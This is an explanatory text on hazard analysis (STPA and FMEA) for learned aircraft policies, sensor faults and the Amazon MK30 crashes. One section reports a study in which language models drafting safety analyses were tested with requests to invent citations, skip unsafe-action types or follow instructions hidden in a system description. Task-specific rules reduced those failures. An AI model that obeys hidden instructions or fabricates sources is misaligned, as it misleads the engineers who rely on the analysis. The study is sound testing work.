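Stakeholders choose the losses, and analysts list the hazards that could lead to them. They link each hazard to its losses so that a reader can trace any unsafe command to the harm it might do. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because "the aircraft flies unsafely" doesn't specify what counts as unsafe.

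Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. For the forest quadrotor, "the aircraft comes within 0.25 m of an obstacle" becomes "the aircraft must stay at least 0.25 m from every obstacle". Under a second constraint, if the aircraft does come closer, something must detect this and prevent a collision. Neither constraint specifies a solution, such as a second lidar, because choosing one this early could lead engineers to overlook a better one.

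The control structure is a diagram of controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive, in which controllers with more authority appear higher. In the quadrotor's diagram, an operator on the ground starts and stops missions, the learned policy sends thrust and rotation rates to a conventional controller, and that controller drives the motors. Sensor data flow back up to the policy and the operator. Thomas (2024) divides each controller into a process model, which represents the aircraft and its surroundings, and a control algorithm, which selects a command based on that model.

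A learned policy has no separate process model that an engineer can inspect, but the engineer can still list the policy's inputs and look for missing information. For example, the inputs to the hovering policy that Saj and colleagues trained do not include the aircraft's mass. When a package drops off, the only trace of the change is in the recent record of motion and commands.

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for one that releases the quadrotor's package.

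| Type | Unsafe control action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Delivery software does not release the package at the target when the battery is too low to carry it home | Aircraft cannot reach its landing pad |
| Given | Software releases the package while a walker is underneath | Package may hit the walker |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Software releases the package before the aircraft has stopped over the target | Package lands more than 0.5 m away |
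| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Release signal ends before both hooks have opened | Load hangs from one side and tips the aircraft |

The second row fits none of the hazards that Senczyszyn and colleagues list for this quadrotor, because those hazards concern the aircraft's motion rather than its load. An analyst who reached this row would go back to the first step and add a hazard, such as "the package falls where it can strike a person".

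Loss scenarios explain why an unsafe control action would occur. The software might check for people only once, from 20 m up, and miss the walker stepping under the aircraft during the descent. Or branches might hide the walker from the lidar. The first scenario requires checks that continue until release, and the second requires delivery spots with a clear view. Scenarios must also cover safe commands that the aircraft fails to carry out. For example, the software might correctly withhold the release, but a worn latch could open anyway.

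New practitioners can get stuck at this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly to guide beginners and partly to help reviewers find gaps. RL-STPA, the source of the forest quadrotor example, adapts STPA to learned policies.

### A landing aborted with little fuel

In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas illustrate the reasoning with an autonomous aircraft that lands under the supervision of a remote operator. Their picture shows the X-47B, an unmanned aircraft that operated from an aircraft carrier. They consider the waveoff command, which aborts a landing. A waveoff is normally the cautious choice, but it is unsafe when the aircraft has too little fuel for another approach.

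The software issues a waveoff as soon as it estimates that the crosswind is too strong for landing. It infers the crosswind at the landing site from sideslip at altitude, the angle between the aircraft's nose and its path through the air, rather than measuring it directly. The designers assumed that this estimate would roughly match the crosswind at the site and considered a separate measurement redundant. The wind near the ground may be much calmer, but the software aborts before the aircraft is low enough to measure it.

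The operator could still save the aircraft by sending an override that forces a landing. But a ground report says the crosswind is acceptable, so the operator expects the aircraft to land. The aircraft's data show that fuel is low but don't include a crosswind reading, and no warning comes before the abort. The operator's natural response is to request another landing. The software aborts that one too, and the operator may send the override late, with even less fuel left.

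No component has failed. An FMEA row for the sideslip sensor would list wrong and missing readings, but here the software draws a wrong inference from a correct reading. The operator's decision is reasonable, given the information on the screen. Considering the inference and the decision together suggests several changes. Engineers could give the software the crosswind reading from the ground, show the software's estimate to the operator, or postpone the decision until the aircraft is lower. They could also reconsider whether a doubtful crosswind estimate should take priority over low fuel.

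A learned policy would have no written waveoff rule to examine, so the analysis would need a different starting point.

### The XQ-58A analysis

Bowers, of the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, faced that problem with the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet. In July 2023, policies trained by reinforcement learning flew it for three hours, according to Mobility Engineering's *AI Algorithms Fly Uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone for Three Hour Sortie*. The presentation describes this as the first flight test in which machine-learning agents flew a drone in group 5, the heaviest US military class. ASDNews' *AFRL AI Agents Successfully Pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie Uncrewed* (2023) lists the preparation: millions of hours of simulation, flights on the crewed X-62 test aircraft, simulations connected to XQ-58A hardware, and ground tests.

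The policies received the aircraft's state, its safety limits and information about other objects. They returned a roll rate, a throttle setting and a load factor, which determines how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the policies before engineers combined them.

The test team had three layers of protection:

- On the aircraft, limiters clipped each command to a permitted range, and an automatic cut-off disabled the policy if speed or altitude went out of bounds.
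- In the autonomy software, training had taught the policies to stay within limits, and a second cut-off let the software disable itself.
- In the test procedures, the remote pilot could disable the policy at any time and had to do so if the aircraft exceeded an abort limit. The team was also briefed on unsafe behaviour that the policy might show.

Before the flight, the team held three STPA sessions. The first lasted four days and combined training with an analysis of the aircraft alone. The second lasted five days, with more training and an analysis that included the policy. The third spent two days on the policy in more detail. The analysts concentrated on flight-test operations and treated the policy as a black box that could do anything at any time. They then examined whether the protection around it could handle every situation.

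This assumption is crude, but it means that nobody has to predict what the network will do. The conclusions can also remain valid after retraining, as long as the policy's set of commands and the equipment around it stay the same. With an FMEA worksheet, by contrast, analysts have to review every row that depends on the policy again after retraining. However, the analysis can't show which bad commands are likely or how to train a better policy.

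In the team's control structure, a test conductor at the top coordinated by voice with the remote pilot, the pilot of a chase aircraft and an autonomy operator. The remote pilot enabled and disabled autonomy mode, and the autonomy operator loaded the policy's tasks. The policy's commands passed through the limiters to the flight computer. Another automatic function levelled the aircraft, steadied its speed and handed control back to the remote pilot. The analysis led to three findings, all about the system surrounding the policy.

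The limiters couldn't stop some unsafe commands because they checked each value by itself. A quadrotor with invented limits shows how this can happen. Suppose that its limiter allows any tilt up to 45° and any thrust down to 80% of the aircraft's weight. Ignoring air resistance, its downward acceleration is

$$a=g\left(1-\frac{T}{W}\cos\theta\right)$$

where *T* is thrust, *W* is weight, θ is tilt and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Starting from a hover, a level aircraft at 80% thrust drops about 1.0 m in the first second. An aircraft tilted by 45° with thrust equal to its weight drops about 1.4 m. An aircraft at both limits drops about 2.1 m, although the limiter would pass each value.

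The XQ-58A's limiters also did not take earlier commands into account. A policy could therefore swing the controls back and forth with growing force, and each command would pass as long as it stayed within the allowed range. Bowers and Thomas recommended adding a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres.

The team couldn't easily change the automatic cut-off's altitude and airspeed bounds, so testing it would have meant flying the aircraft to its real limits. With adjustable bounds, a team could set an artificial floor high above the ground, descend through it and check that the policy switched off. The recommendation was to make the bounds adjustable and to involve testers earlier in the design.

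The last finding was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the policy was doing. A display showed whether autonomy mode was on, but the mode could be on when the policy was not in control. A pilot who misread the display might wait for the policy to correct a dive when nothing was flying the aircraft. Bowers and Thomas asked for an unambiguous indication of the policy's status.

They judged the three layers "effective but imperfect". Test procedures could cover the remaining gaps, but often heavy-handedly. Some problems received only makeshift repairs because the design was already fixed. They therefore recommended applying STPA during design, allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis and including operators and system specialists.

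The presentation gives no count of the unsafe control actions and no comparison with a team using another method. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so his view that the method was effective is not independent. But the three findings don't depend on that view, because another engineer could check each one against the aircraft's design.

### A neural network inside a safety filter

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a system that had not yet been built. It analyses a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network steers a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman, either an X-62 or a Learjet, stands in for a drone but carries a safety pilot. A runtime assurance filter changes the network's commands when necessary to prevent a collision or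 keep the aircraft inside a permitted area.

They listed five losses: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and a failed mission. Their six hazards were:

- coming too close to another aircraft or the terrain
- losing control
- leaving the permitted airspace
- making a manoeuvre violent enough to harm the pilot or the aircraft
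- failing to keep the test data
- failing to carry out the planned operations

The last two also affect safety, because if a test yields no data, the pilots have to repeat it and take the same risks again.

In the control structure, the network sends its command to the filter, which sends a command to a selector. The selector passes on either that command or the safety pilot's. A separate envelope monitor switches the selector to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits on variables such as speed or angle of attack, or if the pilot asks for control. Hobbs and colleagues examined these signals one by one, and their tables include the following entries.

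| Signal | Unsafe control action | Possible scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network to filter | Command would cause a collision or loss of control | Training did not consider the safety constraints | Penalise violations during training, or train with a filter in place |
| Network to filter | Command comes too early or too late | Network is out of step with the filter and the aircraft | Synchronise them, for example with a shared clock |
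| Filter to selector | Command breaks the separation limit | Filter sends feet per second to a selector that expects knots | Use the units and format that the selector expects |
| Filter to selector | No safe command when the aircraft needs one | Crew switches the filter back on when the aircraft is already too close | Check the position and warn the crew first |
| Pilot to selector | Pilot takes over too early and ends the test | Pilot does not know the safety limits well | Cover the limits in every briefing |

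The work changed the design by showing that the crew and the data recorder needed additional signals from the network, the filter and the selector. It also led to a check at the start of each test, because a filter can't prevent a violation if the aircraft begins too close to the boundary or the lead aircraft.

It also exposed a hazard that the filter could create. The filter has no model of jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so it could steer the wingman away from a collision and into the wash, where the wingman might lose control. Hobbs and colleagues assigned the safety pilot to watch for this.

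Some of the requirements need their own analysis. For instance, if the network's signal disappears, the filter is supposed to base its response on the network's last command. That may be sensible for a moment in open sky, but at 15 m/s the forest quadrotor would travel 7.5 m in half a second on an old command, or 30 times its obstacle margin. The filter would need accurate information about the trees to correct the command in time.

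Hobbs and colleagues analyze the filter in much more detail than the network. They give nine scenarios in which the filter sends a command that could cause a collision or another serious hazard, but only one for the network, in which training ignored safety constraints. A policy can fail for many other reasons, including distribution shift. Lee's forest policy, which mostly repeated its previous command, would also not fit the network scenario well.

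Many of the requirements also depend on the safety pilot, who can look out of the window when the instruments are wrong. A delivery drone has nobody on board, so its designers would need another safeguard for each of those requirements. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early-stage research still in progress, and the paper contains no flight results.

### Comparing STPA with FMEA

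Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, assign FMEA to things that are unreliable but not unsafe, and STPA to those that are unsafe but not unreliable. They list several methods, including STPA, for cases that are both. This division is a little too neat, because the quadrotor's FMEA worksheet could include a policy that turns too late, even though no part of the aircraft had broken. But the team had to think of that failure themselves, whereas an analyst using STPA would find it by considering the timing of each turn command.

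*An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test* (McCafferty and Bumgardner, 2024) offers some evidence about how the method works in practice. It analyses a six-motor electric scale model (1:8.5) of an Airbus A320 that an operator flew remotely from a ground station. The aircraft had no learned policy, so the project is useful only for judging the method.

The analysts began with the system's block diagram and at first reproduced most of its wiring. They assumed the Datalink Management Unit was a controller until the design engineers explained that it was an Ethernet switch. Several other assumptions were also wrong. McCafferty and Bumgardner consider the shared understanding that came from these corrections an important result in itself.

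An analysis of 33 control actions found 73 ways they could be unsafe. One was retracting the flaps at low speed, which could cause a loss of control. An operator might do this without realising the aircraft was flying too slowly, because the display showed the wrong airspeed or did not mark the stall speed. The remedies were for the operator to learn the stall speed, compare two displays and say each command aloud before giving it.

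Another scenario closely resembled the XQ-58A pilot's problem. An indicator showed that the guidance, navigation and control computer was healthy and should be able to take over, but not whether it had. The similarity suggests that handovers deserve attention in any aircraft where a person and a computer share control, whether or not the computer runs a learned policy.

McCafferty and Bumgardner report that STPA revealed risks and remedies that the team might otherwise have missed. They compared it with Test Hazard Analysis, the traditional worksheet method in flight testing, rather than with FMEA. They don't give a side-by-side count of what each method found, so the claim rests mainly on their experience.

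They also had difficulty identifying specific hardware and software failure modes, partly because they had excluded commands inside the aircraft and component failures, which an earlier analysis had covered. The method's starting point also contributed to the difficulty. STPA led them to the hazard "aircraft performance is limited" and to a discussion of battery capacity, but they couldn't use it to determine whether they had chosen the right batteries.

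One of their rules excluded unsafe control actions that required several things to go wrong together, such as a bad start-up procedure combined with poor communication and an inattentive operator. This made the list manageable, but it may have hidden other problems because it brought back the single-failure limit that makes FMEA weak on combinations.

STPA normally leaves out probability. McCafferty and Bumgardner found this helpful because nobody could dismiss a scenario by saying that an operator would never do that, so they had to consider when one might. However, a list of 73 unsafe control actions without probabilities can't show whether an aircraft meets a target such as one uncontrolled crash in ten million flight hours. Analysts can rank these actions by the losses they lead to, but need other evidence to estimate how often those losses would occur.

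McCafferty and Bumgardner needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable using the method, and their analysis then took significantly longer than a traditional one.

Regulators have tried STPA on a wider range of systems. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in which specialists from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators, and the International Civil Aviation Organization applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard assessments. The participants then compared their findings with safety problems that had emerged in service, which the organisers had withheld until then. The paper reports that the participants found real flaws that teams using standard methods had overlooked.

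The most striking case in their report is a Rolls-Royce engine control system. Engineers applied STPA after the system had passed its reviews and two years of flight tests, and found 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour. Similar systems, approved without STPA, later shut down both engines unexpectedly on two occasions. According to the report, both events happened as the earlier analysis had predicted.

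This is stronger evidence than a team's impression of its own work, because the prediction came before the accidents it was meant to prevent. But it is not a controlled comparison. A fresh review of a finished design may find new problems whatever the method, and the participants' opinions came from surveys at the end of a project designed to teach them STPA. Thomas was again a co-author. According to the report, STPA teams typically need an experienced facilitator, and the FAA had no guidance for companies that wanted to base a submission on the method. The engine controls were also conventional, so the case doesn't show how well STPA works on a learned policy.

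For the forest quadrotor, the two methods work best together. STPA can identify unsafe commands, such as a late turn or a badly timed release, along with the people and feedback involved. FMEA can cover the motors, wiring, sensors and batteries in detail. When an STPA scenario includes a broken part, both analyses should refer to the same row, so that a change to one prompts a review of the other.

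### Drafting the analysis with language models

STPA is repetitive. With 33 control actions and four types of unsafe control action, the scaled-aircraft team had to consider 132 combinations before writing any scenarios. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gives much of this work to a language model.

An engineer describes the system and its possible control actions, and the model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies, so it can't silently skip a type. The model then writes a safety constraint for each unsafe action. Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, missing links and unverified safety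 standards. If they find errors, the tool blocks the PDF and email versions of the report unless the engineer overrides this with a written reason.

The slots make the analysis complete only for what the control structure includes. If the control structure leaves out the person who enters the delivery address, the program won't create slots for that person's mistakes.

Tetteh and colleagues tested models from five vendors on an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a controller for landing a drone automatically. With the same instructions, the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. They repeated the test with different random seeds on every model except GPT-4o. In eleven of the twelve model-system combinations, the standard deviation of the count was at most 12% of its average. The choice of model therefore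 affected the count much more than the random seed did. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may perform differently.

The list of 183 entries isn't necessarily better than the list of 45. Some of the 183 may be repetitive or wrong, and some of the entries missing from the shorter list may be important. No safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison, so the study can't show which list is better.

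A second experiment tested whether written rules improve the output. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation, omitting a type of unsafe control action or following instructions hidden in a system description. They scored 300 responses from 0 to 2. The average was 1.03 without rules and 1.85 with 21 task-specific rules, such as "do not invent standards" and "make every constraint testable". The share of requests handled fully safely rose from 10% to 80%. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest raised the average only to 1.05.

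The effect is large for a simple change, and a team that uses a language model for STPA has good reason to write similar rules. However, the researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, and the responses were single answers rather than complete analyses. The result shows that the rules prevent certain known mistakes, but not that the model finds more real hazards.

Tetteh and colleagues also used the tool to analyse itself. A keyword scanner checked whether the analysis covered eight safeguards for AI-assisted safety tools, such as keeping a log of model calls and recording the model version. A pair of stronger models covered all eight, while a weaker pair covered three. They attribute the difference to the models' capability. However, the count also rose from three to eight when they expanded the system description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, so part of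 the difference may reflect how much the models wrote. In an earlier experiment, stronger rules had seemed to improve this coverage, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

Reviewers of such an analysis need to check the entries marked "not applicable" as carefully as the hazards. In one set of tests, DeepSeek V3 returned eight incomplete answers, which the tool recorded as "not applicable". The tool also logged what had happened, but a reviewer who read only the finished table could mistake an incomplete answer for a judgement that the command was safe.

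## Handling lost, degraded and false sensor data

Many of the problems that FMEA and STPA reveal for the forest quadrotor begin with a bad sensor reading. For each kind of bad reading, engineers have to know how it affects the policy's commands, how to detect it, and what the aircraft should do next.

A conventional program can run different code when a reading doesn't arrive, but a neural network has a fixed set of inputs and needs a number for each one on every cycle. When a sensor stops sending data, other software has to supply a value. The obvious choices are zero and the last value received, but either can mislead the policy. In the hovering policy that Saj and colleagues trained, three inputs give the distance from the desired position. Zeros there would mean that the aircraft was exactly on target, so the policy would stop correcting its position while the wind carried it away.

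### Forms of sensor failure

| Form | What reaches the policy | Sign to check for | What the policy tends to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A placeholder, such as zero or the maximum range | No new message, or an error flag | Flies on if the placeholder looks like open space; swerves or stops if it looks like an obstacle |
| Frozen | The last good value, repeated | Identical digits while the aircraft moves | Keeps correcting an error that never shrinks |
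| Biased | The true value plus a steady offset | A constant gap from a second sensor | Flies smoothly along a shifted path |
| Noisy | A value that jumps around the truth | Large scatter between successive readings | Sends jerky commands, and may oscillate |
| Delayed | A correct value for an earlier moment | An old time stamp, or readings that lag behind the motion | Turns late, then overcorrects |
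| False but plausible | A wrong value within the normal range | Nothing in the reading itself; only a conflict with other evidence | Responds correctly to a situation that does not exist |

A frozen sensor can be easy to miss because its driver may keep sending the last value with a fresh timestamp, which passes a check on the message's age. A more reliable check looks for the small random changes that almost every working sensor produces.

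Treating one fault can also introduce another. Averaging the last ten readings from a noisy range sensor cuts the random error by a factor of about three, but the average lags by 4.5 cycles. At 50 readings a second and 15 m/s, the forest quadrotor flies 1.35 m in that time, more than five times its obstacle margin.

A plausible false value can be worse than no value. A missing reading shows that the sensor isn't working, so the aircraft can slow down or switch to another source. With a false reading, the software continues normal operation and can issue a command that would be right if the reading were true. For example, if the height reading disappears during a landing, cautiously designed software keeps the motors running until it has other evidence of contact with the ground. If the reading falsely drops to zero, the same software may stop the motors in the air.

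If a sensor falsely reports a height of zero in flight and the rest of the observation is the same as for a landed aircraft, more training can't teach the network to tell the two cases apart. It receives the same input in both, so it has to return the same command.

### Two MK30s that lost power in the air

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed after false height readings at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the first drone had dropped its package and was returning to land in light rain when its software cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 m). Four minutes later, the second drone's software did the same at 183 feet (56 m). A fall from 66 m takes about four seconds, so an operator would have had little chance to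 intervene.

According to National Transportation Safety Board documents reviewed by Bloomberg, faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers. A software update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain.

The NTSB's formal finding does not mention rain or lidar. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the board's record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes an NTSB statement to the New York Post that confirms the false touchdown.

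The accounts conflict on the weather. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The record lists visual flying conditions, but light rain can fall in good visibility. The false altitude, the software update and the loss of power are not in dispute.

Dust may be another trigger besides rain. Amazon later wrote that dust around Phoenix could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, produce a wrong altitude reading. Amazon said this had never caused a safety event in service, but it paused the fleet to make changes.

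Before the crashes, Amazon had tested the MK30 for light rain. Amazon describes submerging spinning motors and spraying the aircraft at different angles and pressures. These tests can show whether the hardware keeps working when wet. Engineers would need a different test to find out what height the lidar reports through falling drops, and they would have to repeat it after any update to the lidar software.

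#### The removed switches

The earlier MK27 had two squat switches, metal prongs underneath that pushed in when the aircraft touched down. One of Bloomberg's sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. The reason is unclear, but the MK27 could land in customers' yards, while the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet (4 m). Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg the switches might have prevented them.

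Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident.

The objection is partly fair. An MK30 with switches would also have had different software, and contact sensors can give false signals too, as on the Mars Polar Lander. But under the two-of-three rule, a false lidar reading could not have confirmed a landing by itself, as it apparently did on the MK30. If each switch wrongly read "pressed" once in 1,000 flights (an invented figure) and the two failed independently, a false lidar reading would have led to a shutdown about once in 500 cases.

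Other inputs can serve as the second source in place of squat switches. Kudrna said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the switches and now uses several sensor inputs, so that one errant lidar reading can't cause an accident. She declined to describe how the system works. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the updates, including changes to altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025.

#### Whether a learned function was involved

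Nobody has shown that a learned policy caused the crashes. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the cause as an "AI malfunction", but its summary is labelled as AI-generated. The MK30 uses machine learning to recognise people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft, but the NTSB's stated cause concerns an altitude indication and a software update.

The accident is still relevant to learned policies because many of them take height as an input. It also shows why the shutdown function needs its own row in the worksheet, since another program can turn off the motors even when the policy correctly commands enough thrust to stay in the air.

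### Checking sensors against each other

A consistency check compares two measurements of the same quantity and asks whether their difference is larger than ordinary errors would explain. For two height estimates, the score is

$$z=\frac{|h_1-h_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard errors, which describe the typical size of each sensor's random error. Suppose the lidar reports 0 m while a second source reports 66 m, the height of the first MK30, with a standard error of 2 m. If the lidar's normal error is small enough to ignore, the score is 66 / 2 = 33. With a threshold of 5, the software should refuse to treat the aircraft as landed.

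A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more faults. If errors are normally distributed and independent from one check to the next, a threshold of 3 standard deviations gives a false alarm about once every seven seconds at 50 checks a second, while a threshold of 5 gives one about every ten hours. Real sensors produce extreme errors more often than a normal distribution predicts, so engineers should set the threshold from flight logs. They can also require several failed checks in a row before raising an alarm, though this delays the response.

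A threshold as high as 5 lets moderate errors through, since with a standard error of 2 m any difference below 10 m passes. If the lidar falsely indicated that an MK30 was on the ground while it hovered at its package-drop height of 4 m, the score would be only 2. The check would miss this error, which it easily catches at 66 m, even though a customer might be nearby. The aircraft needs a more precise second measurement close to the ground. A standard error of 0.3 m would raise the score at 4 m to about 13.

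#### Checking before combining

The comparison has to happen before the software combines the readings. A Kalman filter gives more weight to the source with the smaller expected error. Suppose the filter's estimate is 66 m with a standard error of 2 m, and the lidar, with a nominal standard error of 0.1 m, reports 0 m. The filter moves its estimate by

$$K=\frac{2^2}{2^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.9975$$

of the difference, which leaves an estimate of about 0.16 m. A check made after this step would find that the lidar and the estimate agree almost perfectly.

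The same problem can develop slowly. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a "drag-off" attack, in which a transmitter first matches the real GPS signal and then gradually moves the reported position away from the true one. Suppose the false position moves by 0.5 m a second and the expected error is 2 m. If the filter largely adopts each new position, the score stays near 0.25, but after a minute the aircraft's position estimate is about 30 m off.

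An independent reference makes slow errors easier to catch, because engineers can average the differences between the sensor and the reference over time. Averaging 100 independent differences reduces a standard error of 2 m to 0.2 m. A constant offset of 1 m, which is too small to detect in any single comparison, is then five times the standard error.

#### Finding the faulty sensor

A large difference between two sensors can indicate a fault, but not which sensor is wrong. Fault detection and isolation covers both noticing a fault and identifying its source. A third sensor can help identify the faulty one, as can physical limits. For example, if lidar readings taken 0.02 seconds apart drop from 66 m to 0 m, the change would require a speed of 3,300 m/s, so the lidar must be wrong.

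In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that compares GPS positions with those from lidar and an inertial unit. They tested it in a flight simulator, in a scenario where tall buildings disrupt GPS. The assistant sorts the differences between these positions into four ranges. It gives no warning in the normal range and always warns the pilot in the most serious one. In the two ranges between, it learns from the pilot's responses when to warn.

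Their formal analysis showed that if the pilot did not respond, the aircraft could keep using an unreliable sensor even though a reliable one was available. The assistant can therefore switch sensors by itself after five seconds if the difference is serious. This delay might suit an aircraft with a pilot on board and plenty of space around it, but at 15 m/s the forest quadrotor would travel 75 m in that time.

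Because the system learns from the pilot, each rejected warning makes a similar one less likely. A pilot who dismisses several harmless warnings may therefore suppress a later one that matters. The fixed rule for serious differences limits this risk.

Other researchers try to learn the links between sensors and faults from flight data. *Causal Learning for Fault and Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Rawal, 2026) uses an algorithm to infer a causal diagram from statistical relationships in the records of one flight with a deliberate engine failure. In the diagram, measured airspeed and measured velocity both feed the same airspeed estimate. Rawal concludes that a bias in one sensor could spread through that estimate despite the apparent redundancy.

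The warning is sensible, but the diagram is weak evidence for it. One arrow runs from altitude to engine failure, although the experimenters caused the failure. Rawal also calculated thrust from the throttle setting and commanded airspeed instead of measuring it, so some of the link between throttle and thrust comes from the formula. As Rawal acknowledges, a single flight can't show that the relationships hold for other aircraft.

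### When a backup shares the fault

Adding a second or third sensor helps only to the extent that the sensors fail for different reasons. In an invented example, an aircraft carries three identical lidars and stops its motors when at least two report the ground. In dry air, each lidar gives a false ground reading on 1 approach in 10,000. In rain, which affects 5% of approaches, each gives one on 1 approach in 10.

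Across all weather, each lidar is wrong on about 0.5% of approaches. If the three lidars erred independently, false landings would occur on about 8 approaches in 100,000. The actual number is about 140, because almost all the errors occur in the same 5% of approaches, those made in wet weather. This figure still assumes that the lidars err independently of one another in rain. If their shared software misreads the same rain in the same way, the number rises to about 500, and the two extra lidars prevent almost no false landings.

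Amazon says its engineers look for shared power sources and design them out, but shared data can be harder to notice. The MK30 has a separate computer that monitors the main flight controller and can hand over to a backup, and Amazon said in 2024 that no single point of failure could cause a loss of control. However, the backup may still receive the same false height reading as the main controller.

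Traffic separation can have the same weakness. Small drones often broadcast positions from their own GPS receivers, so interference across an area can corrupt both an aircraft's own position and those of its neighbours. An identical offset for every aircraft would cancel out when the software calculated the distances between them, but signals reflected from buildings can cause different errors in aircraft a short distance apart. Zongo and colleagues cite position errors of 10 to 60 m in cities.

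Designers can combine sensors that work on different physical principles, so that a single cause is less likely to make them all fail. A barometer can estimate height without sending a beam through rain, though weather changes and propeller airflow affect its reading. A contact switch detects the ground directly, but mud can jam it. Each extra sensor adds mass, uses power, and needs calibration and maintenance.

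A cross-check on whether the aircraft has landed may need no new sensor. Before stopping the motors, software could reduce thrust to 90% of the aircraft's weight and read the accelerometer. On the ground, the surface supports the remaining weight and the accelerometer still reads 1 g. In the air, it reads about 0.9 g, so the software restores thrust. A hovering aircraft would lose about 12 cm of height in a half-second test. The method requires a good estimate of the aircraft's weight, whether or not it is carrying the package.

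If the aircraft requires more evidence of a landing, the propellers may keep turning on the ground when a jammed switch or a poor weight estimate blocks confirmation. This risk is more serious on the MK30 than on the MK27 because the MK30's propellers are more exposed. The worksheet needs rows for both a shutdown in the air and a failure to shut down after landing.

### Training with bad readings

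Engineers can also expose a policy to sensor failures during training. They might remove lidar readings from some directions, freeze the position estimate or add an offset to GPS, then reward the policy for flying safely despite the fault. An extra input can indicate whether each reading is valid, so that the policy can distinguish a reading of zero metres from a missing one. A record of recent observations helps the policy keep working through short gaps in the data.

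The faults used in training need realistic durations. A policy trained only with single missing readings may learn to rely on the previous reading, which won't help during a ten-second outage. Such training can also reduce performance under normal conditions, as it did when Saj and colleagues trained a policy under random disturbances.

Zongo and colleagues tested a more targeted approach in simulation. Their aircraft, modelled on the MK30, follow two routes of about 10 km that cross and later merge. Once a second, a learned policy commands each aircraft to keep its speed or to slow down or speed up by 2.57 m/s. The policy receives the position, heading, speed and remaining distance of its own aircraft and of up to five others within 500 m.

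With probability *R*, the simulator replaces the true observation **S** with a false one, **Ξ**:

$$\boldsymbol{\Xi}=\mathbf{S}-\boldsymbol{\kappa}\odot\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla V(\mathbf{S})\right)$$

Here *V* is a network's estimate of future reward, and its gradient shows whether increasing each input would raise or lower that estimate. The formula shifts every input by its maximum permitted error, **κ**, in the direction that makes the situation look worse. The limits include 60 m along each horizontal axis, 2 m/s of speed and 5° of heading. If the positions of two aircraft shift in opposite directions along one axis, the apparent gap between them can be wrong by 120 m along that axis.

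Zongo and colleagues first trained a policy on clean data, then trained a second with *R* ranging from 0 to 0.5. They calculated the second policy's rewards from the aircraft's true positions. One penalty discouraged it from changing its decisions when the observation was false. Another kept its decisions on clean data close to those of the first policy.

They ran 100 simulated episodes and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft came within 100 m of each other. With clean data, the policies performed about equally well. The ordinary policy kept near-collisions close to zero until about 25% of observations were false, and the robust policy until about 35%. When 95% were false, the ordinary policy averaged about 18 near-collisions per episode and the robust policy about 5.

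Without the penalty that kept the policy close to the original, near-collisions were frequent even with clean data. Removing the penalty for inconsistent decisions instead caused performance to drop sharply once more than half the observations were false.

Moving the point of failure from 25% to 35% is a useful but fairly modest gain. The comparison also included no other robust method, so it can't show whether the formula works better than simply adding random errors during training.

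The timing of the errors is a larger limitation. The simulator uses an independent random draw each second to determine whether to corrupt the observation. At *R* = 0.35, the chance that five consecutive observations are all false is about 0.5%, so the policy usually receives accurate data soon after a bad decision. In a drag-off attack, every observation is false and consistent with the one before. Zongo and colleagues expect their method's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

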